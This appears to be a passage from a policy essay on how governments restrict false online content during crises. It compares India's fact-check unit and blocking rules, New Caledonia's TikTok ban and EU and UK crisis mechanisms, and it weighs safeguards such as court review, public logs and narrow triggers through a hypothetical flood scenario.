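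### No judge in its own cause

Justice Gautam Patel disagreed with Gokhale, and in September 2024 Justice A. S. Chandurkar broke the tie in Patel's favour. Bar & Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* quotes Chandurkar's main objection, that the unit was "in a sense" the "arbiter in its own cause". The government replied that anyone could challenge the unit's decisions in court, but Chandurkar found this safeguard inadequate. He also saw no reason to check a statement about the government online but not the same statement in print.

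The final order in the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024) weakens Justice Gokhale's argument about malicious falsehoods. Justice Chandurkar agreed with Justice Patel that the words "knowingly and intentionally" did not apply to claims about the government's business, so an honest mistake about a ministry could have broken the rule.

In her 2022 report as the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, Irene Khan took a similar but less absolute position. She wrote that a state may not restrict speech only because it is false, but may restrict disinformation if the restriction meets the three-part test. She agreed that lives depend on information in a crisis and called access to it a "survival right". She therefore concluded that governments should publish more of what they know and let people hear other sources.

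If an official unit had a long record of correcting ministers' own false claims, that would be good evidence against this position. So would deaths caused by a false claim that independent media and public warnings had failed to correct in time.

The objection is also weaker for some questions than for others. A ministry that maintains a dam has an obvious interest in saying the dam is safe, but an emergency agency asked whether it sent a particular evacuation order can check its records and usually has no reason to lie.

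### Narrow controls with an independent check

The Council of State's TikTok ruling also supports this position, because it allowed a suspension only for particularly serious events and only until the authorities could introduce a milder measure.

EDRi and other rights groups objected to the EU's crisis mechanism and wanted a stronger check, with a court regularly reassessing whether measures were necessary. Schwieter proposed making the board of national regulators more independent of the European Commission.

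This position depends on reviewers who are willing to refuse orders. A court might approve every order because they are all sound, or because it sees only the government's evidence. Researchers could check which by comparing a sample of approved orders with the posts themselves. If independent judges with full access to the evidence still approved many bad orders, or usually ruled after the danger had passed, there would be little reason to trust this arrangement over a simple ban on such powers.

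The third position seems the most convincing for counterfeit safety instructions. An official can act at once and a judge can check the decision the same day, so independent review need not delay action. It is much less convincing when officials want to remove disputed claims about the government's handling of the crisis.

### Comparing the overseers

| Overseer | Independence | Speed | Access to evidence | Power to reverse |
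|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | High if the government cannot remove or punish them | Hours to years | Can demand documents, but may accept secrecy | Can cancel an order |
| Legislatures | Low if the governing party has a safe majority | Hours, if members want to act | Mostly what ministers disclose | Can end the whole power, but seldom examine single posts |
| Regulators | Depends on who appoints and directs them | Often months | Can demand data from platforms | Can penalise a company, but often cannot restore a post |
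| Company boards | Separate from the government, but dependent on the company for funds and information | Often months | What the company supplies | Can restore a post if the company has agreed to obey |
| The press | High if journalists can publish freely | Hours | Witnesses, leaks and users' own notices | None, though publicity can make officials retreat |

Judges can draw a restriction more narrowly than the people who imposed it. Bakshi (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Directs Meta To Restore AAP Gujarat's Facebook, Instagram Pages* that in August 2026 India's Supreme Court ordered Meta to restore the pages of the Gujarat branch of the opposition Aam Aadmi Party, on the condition that objectionable posts were removed. A dispute over some posts therefore no longer kept the whole branch off Facebook and Instagram.

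A legislature can be the fastest overseer, as when South Korea's Assembly ended martial law in less than three hours, though it may also never review a measure at all. According to the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative's *RTI reveals*, the Indian government tabled its 2009 blocking rules in both houses of parliament, but the committees responsible for examining such rules never took them up.

Regulators and company oversight boards are better placed to study patterns than to act on a single post in time. Meta's Oversight Board ruled on the fake Haifa video almost nine months after it appeared. The ruling came too late to help people sheltering from missiles in June 2025, but it showed how Meta's checks had failed. Khan noted that many other companies have no public channel of appeal.

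The press has no legal power to reverse decisions, but it has one of the better records of getting them reconsidered. Ridicule in newspapers and Parliament helped persuade Churchill to review the rumour sentences of 1940, and X restored Reuters' Indian account within about a day of wide publicity. Journalists can do this only if they are allowed to report that a restriction exists, so an order that also bans discussion of it blocks the overseers who are quickest to notice a mistake.

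### Secret review and late review

India's blocking rules provide for a review committee of three senior officials, who must meet at least every two months. In 2022 the journalist Saurav Das asked the IT ministry how often the committee had overturned an order. The ministry replied that it had received no such decision since the rules began in 2009 (Das, 2022, *Indian Govt Censored Thousands Of Twitter Posts, IT Body Reviewed None*).

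The ministry issued around 27,000 blocking orders between 2014 and March 2022, almost 10,000 of them in 2020. If the committee met six times that year, it would have had to check more than 1,600 orders at each meeting. Nobody can establish what it checked, because neither the ministry nor the cabinet secretariat kept records about the committee. Some of the 27,000 orders were very likely unsound.

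Confidentiality also weakens the courts. SFLC.in's *Inherent Flaws in the Procedure for Content Blocking* describes a case in which a court cited the secrecy rule when the user's lawyer asked to see the order against an account. The Delhi High Court was more helpful to Tanul Thakur. The government had blocked his satirical website in September 2018 without giving him a hearing or a copy of the order. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) reports that the court directed the government to provide both, though not until 2022.

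Delay can defeat a challenge even when the proceedings are public. In July 2026 Kunal Kamra complained that the government had still not answered his petition against the Sahyog portal. Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond* that the court gave the government until 29 July. The Supreme Court froze the Sahyog cases a week before that deadline.

In New Caledonia, a court considered the TikTok ban while it was in force. The prime minister imposed the ban on 14 May 2024, and nine days later the urgent applications judge of the Conseil d'État declined to suspend it. The Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia* explains that the petitioners had not shown immediate and concrete harm to themselves. The judge also noted that other social networks, newspapers and broadcasters remained available, and that the ban was temporary because the government had promised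 to lift it once order returned.

The full court annulled the ban on 1 April 2025, ten months after the government had lifted it. It objected to the plan to keep the ban until order returned, though much the same plan had reassured the judge who heard the urgent challenge. The ruling came too late to prevent the two weeks of lost access, but it may restrain future prime ministers. Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that the court also confirmed the government's power to rely on "exceptional circumstances" without a specific law, even when it has already declared a state of emergency.

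A judge hearing an urgent challenge to a ban could ask the government to justify it first, because users can seldom prove what they are missing while they are cut off from it.

### What each safeguard prevents

Narrow content categories stop officials from treating criticism as disinformation. Khan's report says Ethiopian authorities accused humanitarian organisations of spreading disinformation when their work did not suit the government, and Mali banned French channels for "false allegations" of abuses by its army. A rule covering only counterfeit evacuation orders would not have allowed either action. Narrow triggers can also work in practice. An industry forum on terrorist content reserves its highest alert for ongoing, livestreamed attacks. Schwieter counts three activations by late 2022, after shootings in Halle, Glendale and Buffalo.

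Keeping censorship separate from government publicity, as Byron Price did in wartime Washington, stops a press office from suppressing bad news. India's fact-check unit was part of the government's press bureau, so it lacked this separation.

Written orders stop officials from changing their reasons later and make it harder to replace a legal order with a private request. La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups that challenged the ban, reports in *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* that the government told the press it was responding to interference by Azerbaijan. In court, a note from the government's own foreign-interference agency showed there had been no disinformation operation on TikTok. The government's legal basis for the ban also became clear only during the case. A written order on the first day would have let people test the government's claims while the ban was in force.

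Notice and appeal let people discover and contest removals. In *The Digital Services Act*, Allen identifies a gap in the EU's rules, which let any number of users report a post and complain if the platform leaves it up, but generally let only the author contest its removal. Viewers should also be able to contest removals, since a post may contain a warning that matters more to them than to its author. Schwieter suggests a fast channel for civil society groups to report wrong removals during a crisis.

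Public logs reveal abuses that no single case would show, such as a ministry that mostly removes posts about itself. Each entry should give the date, the legal ground, the official responsible and the result of any review. A log need not reproduce a dangerous fake or link to it.

Preserving removed material stops officials and companies from destroying evidence, including evidence of their own mistakes. Rights groups criticised YouTube in 2017 for deleting videos from Syria that prosecutors might have used in war crimes cases. Preservation also makes an appeal worthwhile, because a platform cannot restore a post it has erased.

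Giving researchers access to platform data guards against exaggerated claims about the threat or about how well a control worked. Researchers could measure how many people saw a fake before the platform removed it, and how many lawful posts the platform removed with it. Khan and Schwieter both ask for such access. It requires strict privacy rules, particularly where the data could expose people who posted from a war zone.

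A review after the crisis stops bad improvised measures from becoming the plan for the next emergency. Someone other than the original decision-makers should conduct it and publish the findings. Britain's crisis protocol provides only part of this safeguard, because it has companies review themselves and lets them keep the results private.

### A flood, a dam and a satire

Suppose a river is rising above a small town, and three posts start spreading at six in the evening. An AI-generated video shows the regional emergency director telling everyone to leave by the valley road, which is about to flood. A resident filmed muddy water pouring from the base of the dam an hour after the water ministry announced that the dam was safe. A comedian used AI to show the water minister opening a public swimming pool in someone's kitchen.

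Under a broad rule, the ministry may order platforms to remove any "false, misleading or unverified" content about the flood or the official response. Platforms have three hours to comply. The orders are secret, and a committee of officials can make them permanent after 48 hours.

Under a narrow rule, a duty officer in the emergency service may act only against content that fakes an official safety instruction and is likely to send people into danger. The officer must write down the reason, notify the user and enter the order in a public log. The order lapses unless a duty judge confirms it within twelve hours. Even a confirmed order ends when the flood warning does, unless a court finds that the post breaks an ordinary law.

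| Post | Broad ministry rule | Narrow rule with court confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Fake evacuation order | Comes down within three hours | Comes down at once, and a judge reviews the order by morning |
| Authentic video of the dam | Comes down as "unverified", perhaps permanently | Stays up, and the ministry can reply |
| Satire of the minister | Probably comes down as "misleading" | Stays up, perhaps with an AI label |

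Both rules deal with the fake evacuation order without making the town wait for a judge. The officer can compare the video with the service's record of the instructions it issued. The judge should see that record too, in case the director really did give the order and now wants to disown a mistake. The service also has to send a correction to people's phones, because removing the video does not help those who have already set off.

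The dam video is harder because the ministry may sincerely believe that it is old or fake. Let p be the probability that the video is false, F the harm if a false video stays up, and T the harm if officials remove a true one. Removal does less expected harm only if:

p × F > (1 − p) × T, so p > T ÷ (T + F).

A false alarm might mean a miserable night in a school gym and some accidents on the road. Removing a true warning could leave families asleep below a failing dam. If removing a true warning would do nine times as much harm as leaving up a false one, officials should be more than 90% sure that the video is false before they remove it. They can hardly be that sure until an engineer has inspected the dam, and then they can publish the engineer's findings instead of removing the video. The ministry also has a motive to overestimate the chance that the video is false, because it is responsible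 for the dam.

Under the narrow rule, a false post saying the dam has burst would stay up as long as its author didn't pretend to be an official. Legislators could extend the rule to all false claims about physical danger, but the officer would then have to decide whether the resident's video was one of them, and could take down a true warning.

ThePrint's *‘Censorship’ or ‘no impact on criticism of govt’* reports that Gokhale thought India's rule would allow the satire as long as it was not false or misleading. The video is literally false, because the minister never opened a pool in a kitchen. Under the broad rule, whether it stays up depends on whether an official in the minister's own department accepts it as a joke. The narrow rule does not require anyone to judge the humour, because nobody could mistake the video for a safety instruction.

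Britain's crisis protocol would probably not cover any of the three posts, because Ofcom left out natural disasters that have no direct link to illegal content or content harmful to children. The fake order might qualify if a foreign state had made it as part of an interference campaign. Otherwise, platforms would have to rely on their own rules to remove it, even though it is the only one of the three posts that should come down quickly.

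### When courts and parliaments are captured

These safeguards depend on judges who can safely refuse an order and legislators who are free to act on what they find in a log. Kuwait had no sitting parliament during the 2026 war, and Bahrain's parliament voted to limit the courts. Where the government controls the judge, court confirmation mainly makes an order look more respectable.

Some safeguards can help a repressive government. An archive of removed posts preserves evidence for an honest prosecutor, but it also lets the security services identify critics. Members of Schwieter's working group acknowledged that authoritarian governments could abuse the preservation of evidence. Under such a government, an archive held abroad that hides who wrote the posts is safer than one the state can search.

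Capture in one country can also affect others. Allen warns that the EU's Digital Services Act applies to almost all national laws, with few protections against extreme ones. An authoritarian government in one member state could therefore oblige regulators and companies in others to help it censor its own citizens.

Outside institutions can do only a little. Khan wants governments that restrict speech in an emergency to declare a formal derogation so that the UN Human Rights Committee can examine the measures. The committee cannot, however, put a post back online. Companies can refuse to cooperate, as Meta did when Russia asked it to remove posts about the war in Ukraine. In March 2022, Russian authorities blocked Facebook and Instagram. Meta's refusal kept the posts available elsewhere, but people in Russia lost ordinary access to both platforms.

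An election may then be the only way left to remove the people who control the courts and parliament. Hungary's voters replaced their governing party, but voters can do this only if they still hear the case against the government. Emergency rules on false content should therefore never cover criticism of those in power, even for a few weeks.
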